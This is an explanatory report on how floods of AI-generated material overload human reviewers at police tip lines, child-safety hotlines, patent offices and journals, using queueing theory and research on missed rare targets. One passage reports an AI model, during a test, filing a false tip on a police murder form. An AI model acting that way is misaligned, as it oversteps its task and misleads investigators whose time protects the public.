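# How floods of synthetic content erode the capacity of human investigators and overseers

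## How reports and submissions reach a human reviewer

Police forces, child protection hotlines, patent offices, scientific journals and software security teams depend on people who check what outsiders send in. A detective reads a tip, an examiner reads a patent application, a programmer reads a report of a security flaw, and each decides what happens next. AI systems now produce text, images, video and code cheaply and in large amounts, and some of it reaches these reviewers. Synthetic material means any such content that an AI system made wholly or mainly by itself.

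Much of the difficulty comes from volume alone. A team that can examine fifty items a week will do a decent job on forty and a poor one on four hundred, even if every sender is honest. Knowing how an item travels from sender to decision helps show where the trouble starts.

### The path of a tip

A review pipeline is the series of steps an organisation takes from receiving an item to acting on it. The organisation takes the item in (intake), looks at it briefly to decide whether and how soon to examine it (triage), examines it, reaches a decision, and follows up. Organisations use different names for these steps, which often overlap.

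The *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Handling of Tips* (2024), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, traces in detail how allegations of child sexual abuse reach the FBI. Members of the public can contact the bureau's national tip line or walk into a field office. Local police pass on allegations of their own. Others come from the CyberTipline, the US intake system for reports of online child exploitation, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). When a caller to the tip line describes ongoing abuse, the examiner who takes the call has instructions to draft a complaint in Guardian, the bureau's tip management system, and to telephone the field office that will receive it.

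Triage at the FBI mostly happens in what the auditors call the pre-assessment phase. Before opening anything formal, staff may look up public information and search the bureau's own records. They can keep to light methods like these if the threat looks remote and the information speculative. Formal examination has two levels. An "Assessment" needs an authorised purpose and a clear objective, and allows interviews and searches by consent. A "predicated investigation" needs an allegation or a factual basis suggesting a federal crime, and allows stronger tools such as administrative subpoenas and undercover work. A credible report that an unknown person has made and distributed child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can go straight to a predicated investigation.

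As part of follow-up, FBI employees who suspect child abuse must report it within 24 hours to the state or local police force with jurisdiction and, where applicable, to social services. The auditors reviewed 327 incidents and found no evidence of the required report to police in 47 per cent. In 40 per cent, they found no evidence that the bureau had responded within 24 hours to an allegation of active or ongoing abuse. The FBI may have acted in some of these cases without documenting it, but the auditors were worried enough to send 42 of the incidents back to FBI headquarters for possible immediate attention.

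CyberTipline reports usually take a different route. An online platform reports to NCMEC, which sends most US reports to one of several dozen regional task forces. The task force investigates, closes the report or hands it to local police. In *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024) imagine a task force detective who arrives one morning to eight new reports. Two concern single, decades-old images whose subjects are now adults. One contains a horrific new video, which the detective searches for clues for half an hour before realising that the same user appeared in an earlier report from another platform. Three concern the same tasteless meme and take fifteen minutes to close. The detective gets a search warrant for the seventh because nobody at the platform had opened the file, and finds the same meme. The eighth is a chat in which someone is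 blackmailing a child, and the detective sends it to the local police immediately.

The scene is invented, so its timings are illustrative, but it rests on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. The detective spends most of the morning on items that lead nowhere. Triage also takes reviewer time, even when the item is discarded.

### Three inflows that look alike

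People who write about AI and overloaded reviewers often run together three quite different streams of work.

Some synthetic material itself needs investigation. The gravest case is AI CSAM, which is child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI. An investigator who receives it has a possible crime to look into and may also have a child to find, because offenders also use AI to alter existing images of real victims, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records.

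With machine-written submissions, an AI system has drafted a bug report, a research paper or a patent application, and the reviewer has to find out whether its content is right. The submission may be entirely lawful, and even excellent. In a small and odd example from Philadelphia, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test on 18 July 2026 in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police website on unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who heard of it only in October from Anthropic, the model's developer. Triage worked, but it is unclear from Fortune's account whether a person or a filter caught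 the tip. The difference matters a lot for workload, because a filter uses none of a reviewer's time.

Automated detectors also generate reports. A platform runs software over the files it holds, and each file the software flags can become a report. Hash matching, a common technique, recognises a known file by comparing its digital fingerprint with a stored list. The flagged file may be synthetic, or it may be a photograph from the 1990s, so treating detector reports as reports of synthetic material can be badly misleading. Of the 1.5 million reports with a generative AI connection that NCMEC received in 2025, for example, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon's scans of AI training data and contained no actionable information about an offender or victim.

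The streams overlap, as when a detector flags a synthetic image, but they are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A platform can fix a badly configured detector or fill in the report form properly. A journal can limit how many papers one author submits. These measures do little for an investigator who cannot tell whether an AI-generated image involves a real child.

### Cheap to make, slow to check

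In all of these streams, a machine can produce another item in a few seconds, but a person needs minutes or hours to check it, and much longer for a patent application. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions might limit the load on reviewers, explains why checking takes so long by contrasting it with reading a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer already knows that the number is a temperature and can compare it with another instrument. With a page of AI-written text, the reader first has to work out whether each passage is a reported fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, since each calls for a different test. The reader then has to judge the content and respond, for example with a reasoned rejection or a software patch.

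Naito doubts that better AI will close the gap. As errors become rare, reviewers may spend less time on judgment, but partly because they stop looking, and people tend to miss rare errors. Response work grows with the number of submissions that pass, so a more accurate system can create more of it. Naito also suspects that uncertainty about who or what wrote a text slows sorting, but concedes that nobody has measured by how much.

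*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) uses the term "oversight burden" for the total effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what AI tools produce. It draws on reports from software engineers, some of whom said that checking the output took more effort than the tool had saved. These reports are personal accounts rather than timed comparisons. The burden also depends on the job, and AI-written code for complicated business rules can need several rounds of review.

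Checking can take as little effort as making where a mechanical test settles the matter, and Naito leaves such fields out of the argument. Hash matching automates only part of the checking. At NCMEC, staff look at a file at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. Software can then recognise each exact copy with almost no effort, but a person still has to review any file that nobody has labelled.

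The gap between the effort of producing an item and the effort of reviewing it would do little harm if the number of items depended on the number of reviewers. This is roughly the case in some places, such as a hospital whose own doctors use AI to help with diagnosis, where the volume follows the hospital's caseload. But where intake is open, anyone may file a patent application, send a paper to a journal or fill in a police web form, regardless of how many people are available to review it. For a long time the labour of writing held numbers down. Naito observes that institutions could therefore promise to process everything promptly without ever having chosen this as a principle. A submitter with an AI system can now multiply output in an afternoon, while institutions can hire and train reviewers only as fast as their budgets allow.

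### Why some reviewers cannot look away

A journal editor who has too many papers can return some unread. Investigators have less freedom to do this, partly because of the law. US platforms that become aware of suspected CSAM, online enticement or child sex trafficking must report it to the CyberTipline. FBI staff have their 24-hour duty, and when credible information about a serious crime falls outside the bureau's jurisdiction, its guidelines generally require the field office to pass it promptly to an agency that can act. These are mostly duties to report and forward. No rule obliges a task force to investigate every report in depth, so whoever does the triage has to make the hard choices about which ones to pursue.

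The reviewer often cannot tell which reports are safe to drop. Pfefferkorn's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, which draws on the same 66 interviews, treats this difficulty as central to the problem: two CyberTipline reports can look nearly identical, yet one leads nowhere and the other uncovers hands-on abuse. A reviewer who ignores every report that looks minor will sooner or later discard one about a child in danger.

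Missing a single tip can have terrible consequences. On 5 January 2018, someone close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's tip line and described his guns, his wish to kill people and the possibility that he would attack a school. New Hampshire Public Radio's *FBI Received A Tip Last Month About Florida Shooting Suspect* (2018) reports that the information should have gone to the bureau's Miami field office under its protocols, but never did. The following month, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The Justice Department later settled 40 civil cases for $127.5 million without admitting fault. The FBI attributed the lapse to a failure to follow protocol, so the case offers little evidence on whether a high volume of tips causes misses.

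In one case in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's audit, the FBI had received an allegation that someone was sexually abusing a two-year-old. Over 21 months, staff added only one document to the file. It recorded an attempt to coordinate with local police, a staff shortage in the office, and the assigned agent's 24 open investigations.

Agencies are reluctant to leave any tip unread because the stakes are high. FedScoop reported that the FBI now uses AI to help sort incoming tips, but a person still assesses each one.

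### Oversight rules that take time for granted

Laws on AI also rely on human reviewers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to the temptation to trust its output, interpret that output correctly, and override or stop the system. The list does not mention time, and neither does the companion provision for organisations that use such systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, these organisations must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A generous reading of "support" might include enough time. Article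 14 also adds work in one area by requiring two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses.

These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment that delayed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to one group of high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to the rest. They concern AI systems that an organisation itself uses, and would not cover a tip line that strangers fill with AI-written messages. But in both settings, reviewers need time to scrutinise what they approve. Naito complains that oversight mandates set out what reviewers must do without providing for their capacity to keep pace with volume.

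The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, urges organisations to allow enough time for review in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, as a case where this did not happen. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management targets rewarded volume, and many employees passed them through without proper review. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a non-binding self-assessment tool, calls for realistic timeframes, a maximum workload per shift, and no other tasks during oversight duty.

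### The vocabulary of load

A few quantities describe the load on a review pipeline. Suppose a tip desk receives 400 tips a week. Reviewing each tip properly takes half an hour on average, and the staff have 160 hours a week for this work.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | At the tip desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | λ | Items that come in per period | 400 a week |
| Reviewer time per item | τ | Average time one item needs at the required depth | 0.5 hours |
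| Capacity | C | Reviewer time available per period at that depth | 160 hours a week |
| Utilisation | ρ = λτ/C | Reviewer time demanded, divided by reviewer time available | 200/160 = 1.25 |
| Backlog | none | Items received and not yet examined | Grows by 80 a week |
| Coverage | none | Share of arriving items that get a review of the required depth | 80 per cent |

Review can be thorough only while submissions take no more time to review than reviewers have, that is, while ρ is no higher than 1. Naito uses other letters for the same condition. Capacity includes only the hours free for review, so it excludes the time a detective spends in court or on open investigations. τ is an average over items whose review times vary widely, from five minutes for a meme to half an hour or more for a video.

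Coverage counts only tips reviewed to the required depth. Suppose the tip desk's manager tells staff to spend no more than 24 minutes on each tip. They can now review all 400 in the 160 hours, and the backlog stops growing. But if each tip needs half an hour, coverage has fallen from 80 per cent to zero.

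## How delay and backlog grow as arrivals approach capacity

The tip desk with a utilisation of 1.25 falls behind because more work comes in than its staff can do. But delays become serious well before utilisation reaches 1. A unit running at 95 per cent of capacity has enough time on average for all its work, yet items can take four times as long to get through as they would at 80 per cent. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Engineers such as Erlang developed it in the early 20th century to plan telephone networks, and most of what a review unit needs from it is simple arithmetic.

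### Measuring how full a unit is

A team with capacity C and average review time τ can close μ = C/τ items per period. Its utilisation ρ is λ/μ, where λ is the number of items that arrive per period. For example, a unit with 50 hours of reviewer time a day, whose items take half an hour each, can close μ = 50/0.5 = 100 items a day. If 90 arrive each day, ρ is 0.9.

*Measuring digital crime investigation capacity to guide international crime prevention strategies* (James and Jang, 2013) applies the same ratio to police units and calls it "capacity saturation". μ is awkward to measure. If a unit has a backlog, its staff always have something to do, so the number of cases they close is a fair measure of capacity. If it has no backlog, that number understates capacity because it leaves out spare time. In one example, ten investigators close 500 cases a year and estimate that they are idle for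 a fifth of the time. James and Jang add a fifth to the 500 and get a capacity of 600. The capacity is strictly 625, since 500 cases fill 80 per cent of the available time, but estimates of idle time are probably too rough for the difference to matter.

### Little's law

Little's law connects the number of items in a system with the time they spend there:

L = λW

L is the average number of items waiting or under review, and W is the average time from arrival to completion. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), 100 visitors enter a park every hour and stay for two hours on average, so the park holds about 200 people.

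The law follows from counting the same total in two ways. Suppose a unit starts and ends the month with no items in hand, and count one "item-day" for each day an item spends there. The total equals the average number of items present multiplied by the length of the month. It also equals the number of arrivals multiplied by their average stay. Setting these equal and dividing by the length of the month gives the law. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) credits Little with a proof in 1961 and describes later versions that allow for items in hand at the start or end.

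Little's law holds regardless of how many reviewers there are or the order in which they take cases. A forensic unit that receives 20 phones a week and has 520 waiting or being examined has an average turnaround of 26 weeks if that number is roughly steady. If it is growing, phones that arrive today will take longer than that.

### A unit that can close 100 items a day

To predict delay from the arrival rate alone, we assume that items arrive at random, independently of one another, and that the team handles them in order, like a single very fast reviewer. We also assume that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Under this distribution, the time already spent on an item doesn't help predict how much time remains.

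A new arrival finds L items ahead of it on average. Each takes an average of 1/μ to finish, and then the new item needs its own review, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Replacing L with λW and rearranging gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

For the unit that can close 100 items a day, this works out as follows.

| Arrivals a day (λ) | Utilisation (ρ) | Average time in the system (W) | Average items in the system (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
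| 80 | 0.80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | 1.10 | No stable average | Grows by 10 a day |

Between the first row and the fourth, arrivals rise by less than a quarter, but delay rises twentyfold because reviewers can't save idle time for later. If they run out of items on a quiet morning, the idle hour doesn't help them when thirty reports arrive together after lunch. They have to work off such a cluster with the unit's spare capacity, which falls from 20 items a day when 80 arrive daily to one item a day when 99 do.

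Slower reviews increase delay just as extra arrivals do. If reviewers spend two more minutes on each item to check whether an AI system made it, τ rises from 30 minutes to 32, and μ falls from 100 items a day to about 94. With arrivals unchanged at 90 a day, the average time in the system rises from 0.1 days to 0.27.

*Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) uses this formula for the human stage of review at a scientific journal. It holds capacity fixed because submissions can surge before a journal can find more time from editors and qualified referees. Bichler and Gopal don't regard the queue as a literal description of an editorial office. Their conclusions require only that delay rises as arrivals approach capacity, which is a much safer assumption than the exact formula.

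### Why a few long cases delay everyone

Real review times are often far more uneven than the exponential distribution allows. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula keeps the random arrivals and the single server but accepts any distribution of review times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write the average wait before review begins as

W_q = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c_s²)/2 × 1/μ

Here c_s² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every item takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution. At 90 arrivals a day, the wait is 0.045 days with identical items and 0.09 days with exponential ones. (Adding the 0.01 days of review gives the 0.1 in the table.)

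If 99 items in 100 take a quarter of an hour and the last takes 25¼ hours, the average is still half an hour and utilisation is still 0.9. But c_s² rises to almost 25, and the average wait rises to about 1.16 days, thirteen times the wait when handling times are exponentially distributed.

When a long case reaches the front of the queue, it occupies the whole team for half a day, and about 45 new items pile up behind it. Long cases are only 1 per cent of items, but they fill half of the team's working time, so about half of the items that arrive while the team is busy arrive during a long case. The example exaggerates the effect, because in a real team one reviewer would probably take the long case while the others carried on.

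Bartolucci and Vivo use the formula to show how AI assistance can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In their example, a person working alone needs about an hour per task, with little variation. With an AI draft, the person spends half an hour checking, but 15 per cent of drafts contain errors that the check misses and that later take up reviewer time as rework. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while c_s² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. A manager who looks only at average handling time would miss this increase. Above roughly 0.76 tasks an hour, the AI route has the shorter wait, because a lower average matters more than predictability near capacity. These settings are illustrative and were not measured in a workplace.

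### Arrivals in bursts

Items also tend to arrive in clusters. A platform may send a week's reports at once, and authors crowd around a conference deadline. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that covers uneven arrivals as well as uneven reviews:

W_q ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × 1/μ

The new term c_a² measures how uneven the gaps between arrivals are, as c_s² does for review times. For independent random arrivals it equals 1, and the formula reduces to Pollaczek–Khinchine. If c_a² rises from 1 to 4 at the example unit, with 90 arrivals a day and exponential review times, the average wait rises from 0.09 to 0.225 days.

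According to Bartolucci and Vivo, the approximation becomes exact as utilisation approaches 1 and is reasonably accurate at moderate loads. Burstiness does not change the point at which the queue becomes unstable. A unit with ρ below 1 will eventually work through clusters of arrivals, but it may have a large backlog for much of the year.

### Several reviewers, one queue

If ten people who each close ten items a day replace the single fast reviewer and draw from a shared queue, an item takes a tenth of a day to review, since only one person works on it. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1-ρ) scaling* (Li and Goldberg, 2017) gives the standard result that, for random arrivals and exponential review times, the average number waiting is ρ/(1 − ρ) multiplied by the probability that every reviewer is busy. At 80 arrivals a day, the average time in the system is 0.12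 days, against 0.05 for the single fast reviewer. At 99 arrivals, it is 1.06 days against 1, so the simple single-reviewer formula is good enough close to capacity.

Sharing the queue matters much more. If each of the ten reviewers has a private in-tray and receives nine items a day, an item spends an average of 1/(10 − 9), or one day, in the system. With a shared queue, the average falls to 0.17 days for the same reviewers and workload, because private in-trays leave some reviewers idle while others have a backlog.

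Large teams also cope better with high utilisation. At ρ = 0.9, the probability that an arriving item has to wait is 90 per cent with one reviewer, 67 per cent with ten, and about 22 per cent with a hundred. A national call centre can therefore run at a utilisation that would cause long delays in a three-person forensic unit.

When arrivals and review times vary, queues with several servers are hard to analyze. Li and Goldberg proved the first simple bound on queue length that grows as 1/(1 − ρ) for any number of servers, solving a problem that had been open for over fifty years.

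### Above capacity

At 110 arrivals a day, the example unit's backlog grows by ten items a day. After 30 days, 300 items are waiting, and a new arrival faces a three-day wait. After 100 days, the backlog is 1,000 items and the wait is ten days. Random variation hardly matters at this point, so analysts use a "fluid" approximation, which treats work as a continuous flow and the backlog as the accumulated excess of inflow over outflow.

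A long-run average can hide a period of overload. *Modeling Tradeoffs between mobility, cost, and performance in Edge Computing* (2026) makes this point about computer networks, where an average over quiet and busy hours understates the delay users face at peak times. A review unit with an average utilisation of 0.9 over the year may have spent three months above 1.

Backlogs rarely grow for ever, because some items leave without a review when a lead goes cold, a legal deadline passes or the sender gives up. *Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment* (Zhang, 2009) shows that an overloaded queue can then stabilise, with a share (ρ − 1)/ρ of arrivals lost. For the example unit this is 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent, which is the ten items a day that nobody has time to review. If each waiting item has a 1 in 30 chance of lapsing each day, the backlog stops growing at 300, when ten lapse daily.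 A manager who sees a steady backlog might conclude that the unit is keeping up, even though it is losing 3,650 items a year. The items lost first are those that expire soonest, which are not necessarily the least important.

Senders who give up may also try again. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studied the call centres through which people in Missouri apply for food assistance. Applicants had to complete an interview, but callers gave up or lost the connection on more than half of calls. One plaintiff in the resulting lawsuit called ten times in three days. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, mostly because people could not complete the interview. A judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process.

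Standard staffing formulas assume that a caller who hangs up is gone. Suppose instead that four out of five senders who give up waiting at the example unit try again. The unit receives 110 new items a day and closes 100, so ten senders a day must still leave for good. This means 50 give up each day and 40 of them return, which brings logged arrivals to 150. A planner who ignored the returns would expect only ten people a day to give up. Daw and colleagues conclude that the standard formula leaves centres understaffed when callers try again. Their records did not track repeat calls, so they inferred the pattern from court testimony and from day-to-day correlations in call volume. It is unclear whether people who report crimes or submit papers are as persistent, but a worried parent who hears nothing may well report again.

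In Bichler and Gopal's journal model, delays lead some genuine authors to take their work elsewhere, so a flood of worthless papers drives out good ones. An overloaded institution can also keep its queue short by letting review become a formality. Naito expects this wherever volume persistently exceeds capacity, anyone can submit with little effort, and the reviewers or their organisation are blamed for missed errors.

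### Why a backlog outlasts the surge

Suppose the surge to 110 arrivals a day lasts for 30 days and then ends. The unit still has 300 items waiting, and it can reduce them only with the capacity that new arrivals leave free:

recovery time = backlog/(μ − λ)

If arrivals return to 90 a day, the unit has ten spare reviews a day and needs another 30 days to recover. At 95 arrivals it needs 60 days, and at 99 it needs 300. A month of moderate overload can therefore leave a nearly full unit with a backlog for most of a year. If a badly configured detector sends 3,000 reports in an afternoon and each needs a full review, the unit will take 300 days to clear them even at its usual 90 arrivals a day.

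A backlog clears sooner if some items drop out, but those items are never reviewed. *Aortic stenosis post-COVID-19* estimates how long hospitals in England would need to clear a waiting list for treatment of a severely narrowed heart valve. Patients leave the list when extra capacity allows them to be treated, or when they die. If B is the backlog, s is the spare capacity per day and d is the daily drop-out rate, the time to clear the list is ln(1 + dB/s)/d. With 300 items, ten spare reviews a day and a daily drop-out rate of 1 in 30, the backlog clears in 21 days instead of 30, and about 92 of the items leave without a review.

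Scotland's hospitals show how hard a backlog can be to clear. Shah, Jeffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on elective care backlog trends*, found that the waiting list for planned care grew from about 361,000 at the start of 2020 to 684,000 at the end of 2023. The main cause was lost capacity, not a surge of patients. An average of 438,000 cases left the list each quarter in 2019, but only 371,000 in 2023. These figures include patients who died or no longer needed treatment, so they somewhat overstate the care delivered. The researchers estimate that removing the pandemic backlog would take a gradual 20 per cent increase in capacity over three years, which would bring hospitals only slightly above their 2019 level. With no increase, they projected a list of about 908,000 by the end of 2026.

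### Where investigation units depart from the model

Most of these assumptions are false for real units. The comparison of λ with μ and the backlog arithmetic are still fairly reliable, because they only count hours of work. The delay formulas depend much more on the assumptions, so a figure such as 0.2 days is best read as a rough guide to how steeply delay rises.

The formulas assume that λ and τ stay constant. In police forensics both have tended to rise. *Battling the Digital Forensic Backlog through Data Deduplication* (2016) lists more cases, more devices per case and more data per device as the main causes of backlogs. If each of these grows by 10 per cent and review time grows in proportion to data, the total load rises by a third, which would take a unit from 75 per cent utilisation to almost 100 per cent.

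The formulas also assume that closed items never return. If one in twenty closed items comes back for a full second review, 95 new arrivals a day lead to 100 reviews a day, which leaves no slack in a unit that can complete 100.

Reviewers are rarely interchangeable either. James and Jang point out that an idle investigator may be unable to help with a colleague's case. If a unit has plenty of general staff but only one person who can examine encrypted phones, C should be that person's hours. Cases also wait on outsiders, such as a court that issues warrants or a police force abroad. In one of James and Jang's examples, a country expands its investigation unit and sends more requests to a partner that is already at capacity. The requests join the partner's backlog, and the new investigators wait for replies.

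Few units work strictly in order of arrival, since triage moves urgent cases forward and leaves others waiting longer. Every calculation here also holds τ fixed regardless of queue length, but reviewers may hurry when they see the queue growing.

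## Why reviewers check less and miss more under load

Reviewers cut checks short when they are busy, overlook problems that rarely come up, and can slow down after weeks of heavy work. The delay formulas leave out these effects and use the same speed and the same share of problems caught however long the queue is. The evidence comes mostly from studies of patent examiners, radiologists, hospital staff and volunteers in experiments. None of these studies measured police investigators or tip-line staff, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effects at a tip desk than to their size.

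### Which items to leave unchecked

A busy reviewer can have good reason to check less, even when fully alert. Bartolucci and Vivo show this with a simple model of a person who checks AI drafts. After a quick look, the reviewer puts the probability of a serious error at π. Checking for r hours lowers that risk to πe^(−κr), where κ is the effectiveness of review. With κ = 2, an hour of checking removes about 86 per cent of the risk, and a second hour removes 86 per cent of what remains. A missed error causes a loss K. Each hour of checking has a congestion cost θ, because everything else in the queue has to wait. The reviewer therefore chooses r to minimise

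θr + Kπe^(−κr)

When a check begins, it reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour and costs θ per hour. If κKπ is smaller than θ, even the first minute is a waste. The reviewer should therefore check an item only if its perceived risk exceeds

π* = θ/(κK)

Above this threshold, the reviewer continues until the benefit of another minute equals its cost, so the review time is r* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ).

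With κ = 2 and K = 10, the threshold π* is 5 per cent when θ is 1 and 20 per cent when θ is 4. An item with a 10 per cent risk gets 21 minutes of checking when θ is 1 and none when θ is 4. For an item with a 50 per cent risk, checking time falls from 69 minutes to 27. Checking always stops when the remaining risk reaches π*, so the chance that a checked item goes out with a serious error rises from 5 per cent to 20 per cent.

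The congestion cost, θ, depends on how busy the unit is. Bartolucci and Vivo set it equal to the cost of the extra waiting that a small increase in average review time causes for everyone in the queue. Under the single-reviewer formula, θ contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ)², which quadruples as utilisation (ρ) rises from 0.8 to 0.9. That alone would raise the threshold from 5 to 20 per cent. Skipping checks then eases congestion and lowers θ, although missed errors can return as rework and raise it. The process settles when the θ reviewers act on matches the θ the queue produces. There may be several such points, and Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested one.

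In one example, the same number of drafts arrive, but more of them are risky. The threshold rises from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent, so reviewers let more doubtful drafts through, and the average wait more than doubles.

Child protection has this problem too, even though a missed case does so much harm that K must be enormous. If K is higher for every item, reviewers check more, the queue lengthens and θ rises too. In a unit that is already almost at capacity, the threshold hardly moves, because reviewers have no hours to spare. A high K helps only if it differs between items, so that reviewers can move time from trivial items to grave ones.

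The model's numbers are illustrative, and it assumes that a quick look reveals something useful about risk. That assumption is less certain for synthetic material, because fluent AI text lacks some familiar warning signs, such as clumsy writing. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that outsiders may learn to exploit a fixed threshold, and suggest making some checks random where this is a danger.

### Half the time per patent application

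The best evidence on what professional reviewers do with less time comes from the US Patent Office. It allots examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts the allotment by 10 to 15 per cent at each promotion. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts as a natural experiment. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, across 1.4 million applications handled by some 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners were not simply getting easier ones.

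Between GS-7 and GS-14, a patent examiner's grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. The average grant rate was 68 per cent. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier publications. Haste leads to approval because the law presumes an application is valid, and an examiner who cannot set out a reason to refuse it must grant the patent.

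Promotion also changes other things. Senior examiners have more experience, and from the upper part of GS-13 they can sign off some of their own work. But grant rates had already risen by 3 to 10 points by GS-12, before any change in supervision. It is also unlikely that examiners simply grew laxer over the years, because grant rates jumped on promotion to GS-14 and then fell by about two points by the fifth or sixth year in the grade.

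The higher grant rate seems to reflect more mistakes, and not simply that junior examiners were too strict. Owners were less likely to renew patents from examiners with less time, and later patents cited them less. Later work by Frakes and Wasserman, described in a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, also suggested more mistakes, based on court and administrative challenges in the United States and the decisions of foreign patent offices. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation.

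The Patent Office sets these hours by pay grade, so the study shows what happens when an employer cuts τ and is weaker evidence of how examiners react to a growing backlog. The direction of the error may also differ elsewhere. At a tip desk, closing a report usually takes less work than pursuing it, so the same pressure would probably lead reviewers to miss cases.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

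A flood of worthless items can make reviewers less accurate even if they have time to look at everything. Suppose a tip desk receives 400 tips a week, 20 of them about a child in danger, and a flood adds 1,600 worthless tips. Those 20 fall from 5 per cent of the total to 1 per cent. Even if the desk hired enough people to read all 2,000 properly, it could still miss more of the 20 than before, because people tend to overlook things they seldom find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

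Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists screening for breast cancer miss more cases when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 scans with cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary workload, where about 1 per cent of scans showed cancer even with these additions. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session, in which half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the ordinary workload were found by all six. False alarms rose from 20 to 27 per cent in the second reading, but that difference could be due to chance.

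The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, yet they missed fewer cancers. A better-controlled test would be difficult, because a hospital could hardly raise the share of cancers in its real workload to 50 per cent.

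Reviewers may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who reliably finds common offences may therefore still miss an unusual one in the same queue.

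Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner and are more inclined to dismiss an ambiguous shape. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses in the laboratory were slips by people who had seen the target but answered too fast, and that such misses were easy to reduce. That seems a less likely explanation for radiologists, who have to write up a finding. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether their thoughts had been elsewhere. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when the T was rare. The participants were paid online volunteers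 doing a dull task with nothing at stake, so an investigator's mind may wander less.

The low-prevalence effect has been hard to reduce. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image the searcher had not yet looked at. Using two searchers has had mixed results. The researchers instead mixed in displays with known targets and told people afterwards where the target had been. In an experiment with 102 students, adding 50 of these test displays to 250 real ones improved detection of the real targets. Airport security already projects fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff.

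But test items take up reviewer time. At the rate used in this experiment, they would add a fifth to the number of items, enough to raise a unit's utilisation from 80 to 96 per cent. The benefit also went mainly to targets that resembled the test items, so a tip desk would need realistic examples of the cases its staff are most afraid of missing.

### Vigilance and trust in machines

Older research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals, also found that people miss more when signals are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments were brief, while a screener can look at an image for as long as necessary. Most investigators are more like screeners, since a report stays open until they close it. The radiology results are probably a better guide for them than the vigilance experiments.

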